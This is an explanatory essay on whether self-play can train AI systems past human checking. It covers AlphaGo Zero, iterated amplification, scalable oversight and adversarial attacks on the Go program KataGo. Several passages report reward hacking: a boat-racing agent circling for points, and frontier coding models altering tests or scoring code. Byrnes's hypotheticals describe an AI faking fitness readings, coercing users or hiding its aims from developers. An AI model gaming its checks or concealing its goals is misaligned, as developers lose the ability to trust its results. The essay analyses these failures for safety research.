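# Self-play as a route to scalable oversight: how far AI systems can train on tasks that humans no longer check

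## What self-play is and what it means to stop checking

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which its opponents, partners or tasks come from copies or earlier versions of the system itself. Arthur Samuel used it for a checkers program in 1959, and Gerald Tesauro used it for the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing only against itself, and researchers have since applied the method to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Self-play is attractive because nobody has to mark each move or answer, so training can continue for as long as the computers run, perhaps past the level at which any person could do the marking. The marks still have to come from somewhere, though, and much depends on what that source is.

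### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it tries. The model in training is called the policy, meaning a rule that turns a situation into an action or answer. The reward is a number that measures how well that action or answer turned out. The update then slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely and badly rewarded behaviour less likely.

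"Well-rewarded" is relative. In one common method the model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns credit according to how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets four right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a credit of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer earns the average reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A system that learns this way needs questions near the edge of its ability, which is one reason to want it to write its own.

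For chatbots, the rewards came at first from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample replies and then ranked a model's replies to about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. In the last stage, the policy practised on about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored all its replies without a person checking each one.

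Mathematics and programming allow a more direct method. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on questions with known answers. A simple rule compared the model's final answer with the known one; for programming tasks, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, so programs scored about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But somebody had to supply the questions and the reference answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that automatic scoring does not by itself end that work, because every new task still needs its own answer or test.

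### How AlphaGo Zero trains

Go needs no answer key because its rules decide who has won. It is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a neural network with random parameters and gave it no human games to study. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability $p$ for each move and a value $v$, which is its prediction of who will win.
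2. A tree search improves on that proposal. It runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play into the future. The search favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result feeds into the average for every move along the way. At the end the search has visited some moves far more often than others, and it converts these visit counts into a better set of move probabilities, $\pi$.
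3. The program plays a move according to $\pi$, searches again for the other side, and carries on to the end of the game. The rules give the winner, $z = +1$ or $-1$.
4. The update moves the network towards the search result and towards the actual winner, by reducing the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the parameters $\theta$ from growing too large.

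A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network a better target. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), described this as the network chasing a moving target as it learns to pick directly the moves that the search takes 1,600 steps to find. To guard against regression, a new network replaces the current best in generating games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

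Silver and colleagues ran the procedure twice.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent in the test match | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

The search accounts for much of this strength. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the fully trained program was rated 5,185, while its network alone, playing its top-ranked move without search, was rated 3,055. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of starting training.

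People supplied the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board, and the fact that Go stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected, but no opinion about any position. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that this is enough because somebody wins a game of Go even when both sides play at random, so the training signal is tied to a real result from the first game. Few tasks outside games have this advantage.

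### Contests and task-setting

AlphaGo Zero learns by playing Go against itself. Both sides have the same task, and the difficulty adjusts automatically because the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. Debate is also a contest, in which two copies of a model argue before a judge, but the winner depends on the judge's verdict rather than the rules of a game.

Self-play can also give the copies different jobs, so that a proposer invents tasks and a solver attempts them. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the two Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world, for instance by opening a door and switching off a light, and then stops. Bob must put everything back as it was or, where the world allows a reset, repeat what Alice did. If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the times that they take and $\gamma$ is a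 scaling constant, the rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A)$$

Bob does best by being quick. Alice gets a reward only when Bob takes longer than Alice did, so Alice does best by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. If Alice needs 5 steps and Bob needs 12, Alice's reward is $7\gamma$. Once Bob also needs only 5, Alice gets no reward for that task and has to find another. The tasks therefore get harder as Bob improves, forming a curriculum that nobody wrote. For a simplified world with finitely many states and no chance events, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that the process can settle only when Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were still slow on some route, Alice could get a reward by setting it as a task.

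The set-up is much the same with language models, and *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a compact version. The proposer writes a task and the solver makes several attempts. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, using either a Python interpreter or Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs step by step. A common reward for the proposer is $1 - s$, where $s is the share of attempts that succeed, but the reward is zero if all attempts fail or all succeed. With eight attempts, the proposer receives 7/8 for a task solved once and 1/8 for a task solved seven times. Absolute Zero, a system that writes and solves its own programming puzzles, belongs to this family. Unlike a contest, this set-up leaves open whether a task is worth learning from, because the success rate only measures how hard the task is for the solver.

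### What does not count as self-play

DeepSeek describes the training of R1-Zero as "self-evolution", but it was not self-play by the definition used here, because the model learned from its own attempts at problems that came from elsewhere. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a borderline case. The system starts from a fixed list of 3,323 mathematical problems. For each one still unsolved, the model writes an easier, related problem to practise on, and Lean checks the proofs. The original problems come from outside the system, but the practice problems change as the solver improves, so it seems right to count this as self-play.

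Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger one, also differs from self-play. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the output of R1, and those models learned skills that R1 already had. AlphaGo Zero's network also copies a stronger player throughout training, but that player is the same network with a search added, so it improves whenever the network does, while the teacher in ordinary distillation stays fixed.

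A model can also do better at run time by answering more than once. R1-Zero's AIME score rises from 77.9% to 86.7% when the model answers each question several times and the most frequent answer is used. Nothing in the model changes, so this is not training. Test-time training is harder to classify. In one method that Yang and colleagues describe, a separate model picks out an answer that it scores above a confidence threshold, and the answering model then trains on that answer. The model is learning from its own output, but the method falls just outside self-play because the questions still come from the user and there is no opponent.

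### Three ways to stop checking

"Humans no longer check" can describe quite different situations. In one, a program does the checking, and people could resume it at any time. For example, nobody needs to read the code of a program that sorts lists, because a few lines of test code can run it on a thousand random lists and confirm that each comes back in order with the same items. But the test itself can be wrong. If it checks only the order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

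Training tends to find such gaps. Reward hacking means raising the training score by exploiting errors in the checker instead of doing the task as intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its own vision. Within months, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores on coding tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. *EvilGenie* (2025) records commercial coding agents gaming programming problems in an environment built to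 make that easy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as what happens when training shifts a model towards outputs that raise $\tilde{r}$, the score used in training, but lower $r^*$, what the developers want. The definition applies to any scorer, human or machine. Human raters reward an authoritative tone, an AI judge passes on its own blind spots to the model it trains, and a program that reads only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training to avoid reward hacking.

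People also stop checking when they cannot afford to judge every output, even if almost any single one is easy to judge. Judging a million chat replies at a minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. The usual remedy, which Ouyang and colleagues used, is to judge some thousands of replies and train a model to predict the judgments for the rest. Errors then come from the model's predictions, and paying for more human judgments reduces them. Amodei and colleagues had this situation in mind when they wrote about "scalable oversight". In their example, an office robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. The people in the office could settle each case, but the robot cannot ask them about every object.

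Now suppose that a model writes a long proof at the edge of current research and one step is wrong. An expert may read every line and miss the error. More time may not help, and better experts may not exist. In this third situation, people could not tell whether the work was correct even if they tried. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had this situation in mind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, when they redefined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. From here on, scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors could not reliably evaluate unaided.

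Bowman and colleagues also showed how to study the problem before such systems exist. They gave non-experts an AI assistant that was often wrong and asked them to answer hard exam questions, as well as questions about a text they had too little time to read. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results are encouraging, if modest. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left one out of each group for doing too well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

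Which of the three situations applies depends more on what can settle the result than on how hard the task is. If the same proof is written in Lean, a program can check every step, so the proof is in the same situation as the sorting program. The rules of Go also settle who wins, so AlphaGo Zero needed no professional's approval when it came to favor corner sequences that no professional had known.

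A reliable checker of this kind lets a system's ability grow, but does not by itself ensure that the system still behaves as its developers intended. Christiano hoped that the AlphaGo Zero loop could achieve both. If some step made a system more capable while preserving its good intentions, repeating that step would produce a powerful system that was still well-intentioned. He thought that letting a model "think longer" might be such a step, but that a tree search pursuing a simple goal in the real world would not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that developers could use scalable oversight itself to push AI beyond what people can reliably monitor.

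## The argument for training past human checking, premise by premise

The argument for training AI past human checking starts with the limits of human graders, who are slow and expensive and cannot reliably grade work that is better than their own. AlphaGo Zero avoided these limits because it learned from the results of its games instead of human judgments. If work in other fields could be graded in a similar way, a system might keep improving long after its developers could no longer follow it. The full argument needs five premises.

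1. A contest or checker gives a true signal without a person.
2. The system can keep supplying itself with useful tasks.
3. The signal stays true when the system trains hard against it.
4. What the system learns carries over to tasks that have no checker.
5. The rest of the system's behaviour stays as its developers intended.

Premise 3 is a stronger claim than premise 1. A step counter measures an ordinary person's walking fairly accurately, but not once someone has a reason to shake it.

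Two claims rest on these premises. The ability claim is that a system can keep getting better without people marking its work. This needs only premises 1 to 3 for tasks that have a checker, but also premise 4 for tasks without one, such as economic policy. The oversight claim is that developers could still rely on such a system, and perhaps use it to judge work that they cannot judge themselves. This claim also needs premise 5, which does not follow from the other four. Suppose a model trains for months on proofs, and Lean checks every one correctly. The score does not depend on how the model talks to users, so the model could become less honest with them without lowering its score.

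### Repeating a step that preserves intentions

Christiano's reading of AlphaGo Zero is an early version of the oversight claim. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, and it is unclear where to get one. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* suggests a way round this. AlphaGo Zero's tree search is a policy-improvement operator, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. If $I$ is the operator and $\pi_n$ the policy after $n$ rounds, training makes the next policy imitate the improved version of the current one:

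$$\pi_{n+1} \approx I(\pi_n)$$

The process heads towards a fixed point, a policy $\pi^*$ with $\pi^* = I(\pi^*)$, which further search does not change. If the first policy is aligned and neither the improvement nor the imitation damages that alignment, every later policy is aligned too. Nobody has to judge the final system's work, because the argument starts from a system that people could still judge and applies the same reasoning to each later one.

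The argument depends on each round being harmless. A commenter on the post explained that Christiano ruled out tree search towards a simple real-world goal because the search maximises whatever goal it has, and a strong enough search will exploit even a slight difference between that goal and what people want. Go has no such difference, since people only want the program to win.

Another commenter thought the imitation step was the harder problem, because a network that learns to copy a system's answers might not copy its intentions. Christiano's supporters hoped to catch such failures by testing networks on deliberately difficult inputs and inspecting how they work. The commenter doubted that a system built under those restrictions could compete, and gave a 5% chance that building an aligned system this way would take at most twice as long as building an unrestricted one. Small risks also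 add up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 1% chance of damaging the system's intentions, the chance of them surviving 100 rounds would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Silver and colleagues could catch a bad update by playing the new network against the old one, but nobody knows of a similar test for intentions.

Another difference is that the result of each game corrects AlphaGo Zero, while nothing comparable corrects a model that thinks for longer about an open-ended question. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable.

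Iterated amplification, the method that grew out of the analogy, uses no external reward. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person $H$ who faces a question too hard to answer directly, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The person splits it into smaller questions about costs, risks and who would use each route. Copies of the current model $X$ answer those, and the person combines the answers. $X$ then trains to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits the question and weighs the replies. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate the splitting and combining.

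Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small algorithmic tasks. In one of them, a permutation $\sigma$ sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model must say where item $x$ ends up after many applications. The question splits neatly in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

A model that can follow three applications can therefore help produce training answers for six, and then for twelve. Models trained with this method learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers in the ordinary way, with about twice the computation per question. The method needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell somewhat at each level, because a combined answer is right only if several smaller answers are right.

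These results show that the loop can be stable without an outside score, but a short program split up the problems. As Christiano and colleagues say, the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split up real problems. Iterated amplification also keeps a person, or an imitation of one, in the loop. It replaces premise 1 with the assumption that a person with several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because organisations often outperform individuals and even a 10% improvement would be enough to learn from.

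### Learning in a closed system

It is possible to go further and remove both the person and the outside world. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines a circle of philosophers who talk among themselves, undisturbed, for millennia. "Socratic learning" is the equivalent for AI, a closed system that improves by feeding its own language back to itself. An observer outside can see how well it is doing but cannot send anything in. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any ability under three conditions:

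- Feedback must carry enough information and stay aligned with what the observer wants.
- Coverage must be broad enough, meaning that the agent keeps generating varied experience wherever the observer cares about the result.
- Scale must be sufficient, meaning enough computing power and memory.

Schaul expects scale to be a temporary problem. Coverage is close to premise 2, and feedback combines premises 1 and 3.

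Feedback is the difficult condition to meet, because a closed system can only use a stand-in for the observer's judgment. Reinforcement learning is good at using feedback to correct behaviour, but nothing inside the system corrects the feedback itself. Schaul thinks none of the methods used to train language models in 2024 would meet this condition. Predicting the next word cannot take a model beyond its data, human preferences require humans, and a reward model that imitates those preferences can be exploited.

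Schaul's answer is to use many "language games", each with rules that a programmer could write as code and a score for every player. A reliable score is much easier to design for a narrow game than for everything at once. Something must then choose which games to play, but it can choose after seeing what the system learns from a game. Bad behaviour may be easier to notice afterwards than to rule out in advance. Schaul admits that this choice has no well-defined score. If the system also invents its games, it is an open question whether a measure such as learning progress would keep it varied and aligned.

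The paper's claims are narrower than its title suggests. It makes a conditional case for the ability claim and lists gradual misalignment among the limits. On premise 5, Schaul writes that developers of a real superintelligent system should not simply trust that alignment survives, and would probably check it continually and intervene during training, which would bring back the people whom the closed system left out.

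### Learning from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the ability claim with more confidence. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A system trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the experts underrate. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which are based on measured outcomes such as exam results, the strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. People can still provide a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, but an expert's approval of the recipe would not count.

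The best evidence for the argument comes from mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports premises 1 to 3 for formal proof, but it provides little evidence about fields without a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton disagree with Schaul about closed systems. They write that without data from the real world, even a sophisticated agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Sutton thus supports training past human knowledge but doubts that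 a model can do this with data it generates itself. Silver seems more confident in games. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and is pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

For premise 5, Silver and Sutton sketch a system in which a neural network builds the reward from many measured signals, according to the user's goal. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust the mixture according to the user's satisfaction, so that a little human feedback steers a lot of automatic learning. If the system began to cause distress, its reward would change before the system did much harm. They concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to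 step in when agents act alone for long periods.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on this kind of reinforcement learning, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the training can produce capable systems, but he rejects the plan for aligning them. An AI rewarded for a user's fitness could do well by strapping the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward also includes the user's satisfaction, the AI gains by extracting expressions of satisfaction. Adjusting the mix of rewards does not help if every mix has some flaw of this sort. Developers can fix such flaws by trial and error for now, but Byrnes expects this to stop working once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it.

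Byrnes adds that a system may not pursue its reward. When people avoid a drug because they fear addiction, a learned judgment overrides the reward the drug would bring. Similarly, a system may learn goals that match its reward during training but depart from it in new situations. Byrnes thinks today's chatbots get much of their decency from imitating human writing, a source that a system trained mainly on rewards would lack. Byrnes's later essay *Foom & Doom 2* argues that using AIs to help supervise such systems is unlikely to solve the problem.

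The first part of this objection, that systems game measured rewards, describes a familiar failure, as the boat-racing agent showed. The second part, that a system would hide its aims from its developers, is a forecast about much more capable learners, which Byrnes reaches mostly by reasoning about the algorithms. A commenter suggested, more hopefully, that developers may have to solve reward hacking to get extreme abilities, in which case pursuing ability would also produce tools for alignment. This seems plausible for cheating that spoils the product. It is less reassuring about behaviour that does not lower the system's reward in training, the subject of premise 5.

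### Why Go may be a special case

Noam Brown of OpenAI, who built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, raises a different objection, about ability. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he explains why people find the analogy with Go tempting. The original AlphaGo learned from human games and gained a lot from search, and self-play then took its successors far beyond people. Language models have learned from human text and gained a lot from longer reasoning, so self-play looks like the obvious next step.

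But Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and in such games self-play converges, with a suitable learning method, to what is called a minimax equilibrium. If $u(x, y)$ is the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$, the minimax strategy is the one with the best worst case:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \min_y u(x, y)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the unbeatable strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anybody. A Go player wants this guarantee, but a poker player may not, because the unbeatable strategy wins less from weak opponents than an expert would by spotting their mistakes. In Diplomacy, a negotiation game for seven players, Brown found that the approach did not work well, since players need to cooperate and adapt to each other. Brown compares it to speaking English at a table where everyone else speaks French. *Efficacy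 of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* notes more generally that the guarantee covers competitive games, while most language tasks are at least partly cooperative.

Turning a task into a zero-sum game does not necessarily help. Suppose one copy of a model sets mathematical problems and wins when the other copy fails. The first copy could repeatedly set the multiplication of two 30-digit numbers. The problems would be hard and the answers would be marked perfectly, but the model would learn little that anyone wants. This is an objection to premise 2. Rewarding the proposer for problems of medium difficulty, as CompassPlay does, only partly answers it, because a shorter multiplication can also be of medium difficulty.

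Brown concludes only that self-play will be harder outside such games. *Multi-Agent AI* (2025), the notes from a lecture in October 2025, describes intuitions about self-play as "overfit" to Go and chess. Brown is otherwise optimistic about what AIs will be able to do, and thinks billions of them cooperating and competing over a long time could build up something like a civilisation. Brown cites Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports, as evidence that reasoning models can succeed where answers are hard to verify. That is relevant to premise 4, but it does not by itself show that the skill came from training on checkable tasks.

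Supporters of self-play can also keep the zero-sum games and hope that the skills transfer. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on such games to develop reasoning without problems and answers prepared by people. This avoids Brown's difficulty with the objective but makes the argument depend much more on premise 4.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that the transfer would be broad. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-play had interested him because it needs computing power but no data, but that competing agents learn a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thinks self-play has survived in a different form, in debate, in set-ups where one model tries to prove something and another verifies it, and in AI judges that have an incentive to find mistakes.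 He also thinks competition can produce variety, because an agent that sees what its rivals are trying has a reason to try something else. On this view, self-play may be more useful as a source of criticism than as a general route to ability.

### The same loop for Go, proofs and medical advice

The same training loop could run in three fields. Copies of a model produce work, something scores it, and the model learns to produce more work like what scored well.

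| | Go | Theorem proving | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | The rules | Proof software | A judge, or health measurements |
| Source of tasks | An equally strong opponent | The model, or a list from people | Real or simulated patients |
| First premise to fail | 4 (carry-over) | 2 (useful tasks) | 1 (true signal) |

For Go, premises 1 to 3 hold about as well as they do anywhere. The rules determine the winner, the opponent improves along with the player, and winning is the real aim, so a higher score is real progress. Premise 4 is the first to fail. The network outputs only moves and a predicted winner, so it can't apply what it learned to other tasks, such as preparing a tax return. Premise 5 hardly applies, because a Go program has almost no other behaviour that could change.

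Schaul describes the loop for theorem proving. The system has a list of conjectures and earns a point for each new one whose proof a verifier such as Lean accepts. It can also invent lemmas and keep them as stepping stones for later proofs. Schaul suggests it might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that was still open in 2024. The verifier satisfies premise 1 and most of premise 3, but a correct proof is no use if the formal statement does not mean what mathematicians thought it meant.

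Premise 2 holds in this design only because the model gets points for proving statements on a fixed list, and a lemma helps its score only if it helps prove one of them. If people wrote the list, their judgment of what matters still guides the system. If the model writes the list and gets a point for every entry it proves, it can fill the list with simple multiplications. Premise 4 is the next to examine, because skill at formal proof may or may not make a model better at arguments that no verifier can check.

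Self-play needs a winner, but when two copies of a model each recommend a treatment for the same patient, no rule determines which copy has won. A doctor could decide, but that would bring back human checking and the ceiling that Silver and Sutton complain about. A third copy could decide, but if all three learned from the same outdated textbook, the contest would reward the more persuasive case for an outdated treatment.

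Measuring the patient's health instead, as Silver and Sutton propose, partly rescues premise 1 but makes premise 3 harder to defend. Resting heart rate tends to fall as people get fitter, but it also falls when they take beta blockers, so a system rewarded for lowering it could do well by recommending the pills to people who do not need them. Better measures, such as survival, are harder to fake but take much longer to produce results. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials cannot finish overnight and that this delay may slow AI self-improvement. The delay also slows learning. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games within days, while a treatment meant to prevent heart attacks may need years of follow-up before it gives a single clear result.

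## What game-playing systems show about winning as a training signal

Premise 1 is most likely to hold in games, because the rules determine who has won. In two-player zero-sum games, there is also a mathematical reason to train systems to win.

### Why an unexploitable strategy is a sensible target

The minimax strategy, as Brown's objection brought out, is the one with the best worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game the two players' worst cases meet at a single number:

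$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y) = v$$

The first player has a strategy that earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and the second player has one that concedes at most $v$ on average. If both use these strategies, neither can gain by changing alone, and the pair is a minimax equilibrium. More generally, a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

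A minimax strategy is a suitable target for self-play because it guarantees a minimum result against every opponent, so a system can aim for it without any data on how people play. If two systems train separately and each finds a minimax strategy, neither will do worse than its guaranteed minimum when they first play each other. Separately trained systems have no such guarantee in cooperative games, which causes most of the problems described later.

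Real systems only approach the equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far away they are. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount that a player could gain, on average across the players, by switching to the best possible reply while everyone else carried on as before. In a two-player zero-sum game this comes to

$$e(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ \max_{x'} u(x', y) - \min_{y'} u(x, y') \right]$$ If both players of rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, each could gain a full point by switching to paper, so $e = 1$. If both choose at random with equal odds, $e = 0$. A computer can find the best reply exactly in a small game. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so researchers can only train an attacker and see how often it wins, which gives a lower bound.

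### How self-play can go in circles

Suppose a system learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest copy, and the training always finds the best reply. If the first copy plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again, which makes it identical to the first. Each new copy still beats the one before it in every game, so a chart of those results would show steady progress.

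In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each new copy plays the best reply to the average of all past copies. If past copies have played rock $r$ times, paper $p$ times and scissors $s$ times, then rock scores $s - p$, paper scores $r - s$ and scissors scores $p - r$. The new copy plays the move with the highest score. In this example, if two moves tie, it plays the one that the previous copy did not play.

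| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the latest copy | rock | paper | scissors | rock | paper | scissors | rock |
| Reply to the average | rock | paper | paper | scissors | scissors | scissors | rock |

The moves in the second row still cycle, but the proportions of past moves become more even. After 12 rounds, the record holds four rocks, five papers and three scissors. A perfect opponent gains only 1/12 of a point per game against a player who draws moves at random from that record, and only $1/n$ after $n$ rounds. Only this average over all copies becomes hard to exploit, while the newest copy is still as easy to beat as before, so a system has to keep its old copies or train a network to imitate their mixture.

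Large systems use rougher versions of this idea. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, played about 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league that kept frozen past versions as opponents and added "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. An exploiter could be useful even if it was a poor player overall.

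League training helps, but the agents don't reach the equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in a fighting game, where almost all the agents trained with two-player methods such as leagues were harder to exploit than an agent from single-player training. But a newly trained exploiter still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing a few low kicks.

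### The record in competitive games

With these precautions, and sometimes without them, self-play has produced very strong players over six decades.

| System | Game | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program (1959) | Checkers | One copy learned while playing a fixed copy | Won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong amateur, in 1962 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 (early 1990s) | Backgammon | 1.5 million games | Finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games |
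| AlphaZero (2017–18) | Chess, shogi and Go | 9 hours for chess, 13 days for Go | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against the leading program, Stockfish |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | About ten months | Beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of some 7,000 public games |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | 44 days in a league, after imitating human games | Ranked above 99.8% of active human players |

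None of these systems needed a person to grade its moves. AlphaStar did need human games to start from, because an agent that begins with random clicks in StarCraft almost never finds a workable strategy. Backgammon's dice, which Go lacks, helped TD-Gammon by putting the players in positions that neither would have chosen, so the program practised on a wide range of situations without anybody arranging it.

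### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it learns through much the same loop as AlphaGo Zero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary started from random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions, then stronger ones, and then versions that searched more deeply. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

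The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In Go, two passes in a row end the game. The adversary left a few hopeless stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early, as if those stones no longer counted, although they did under the scoring rules it had trained with. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

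The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training had used, and found a much deeper flaw. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and often that estimate changes only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

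The adversary is a bad Go player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. At least one such cycle therefore survives in Go at a superhuman level, although some researchers had argued that these cycles fade in real games as players get stronger.

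People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose.

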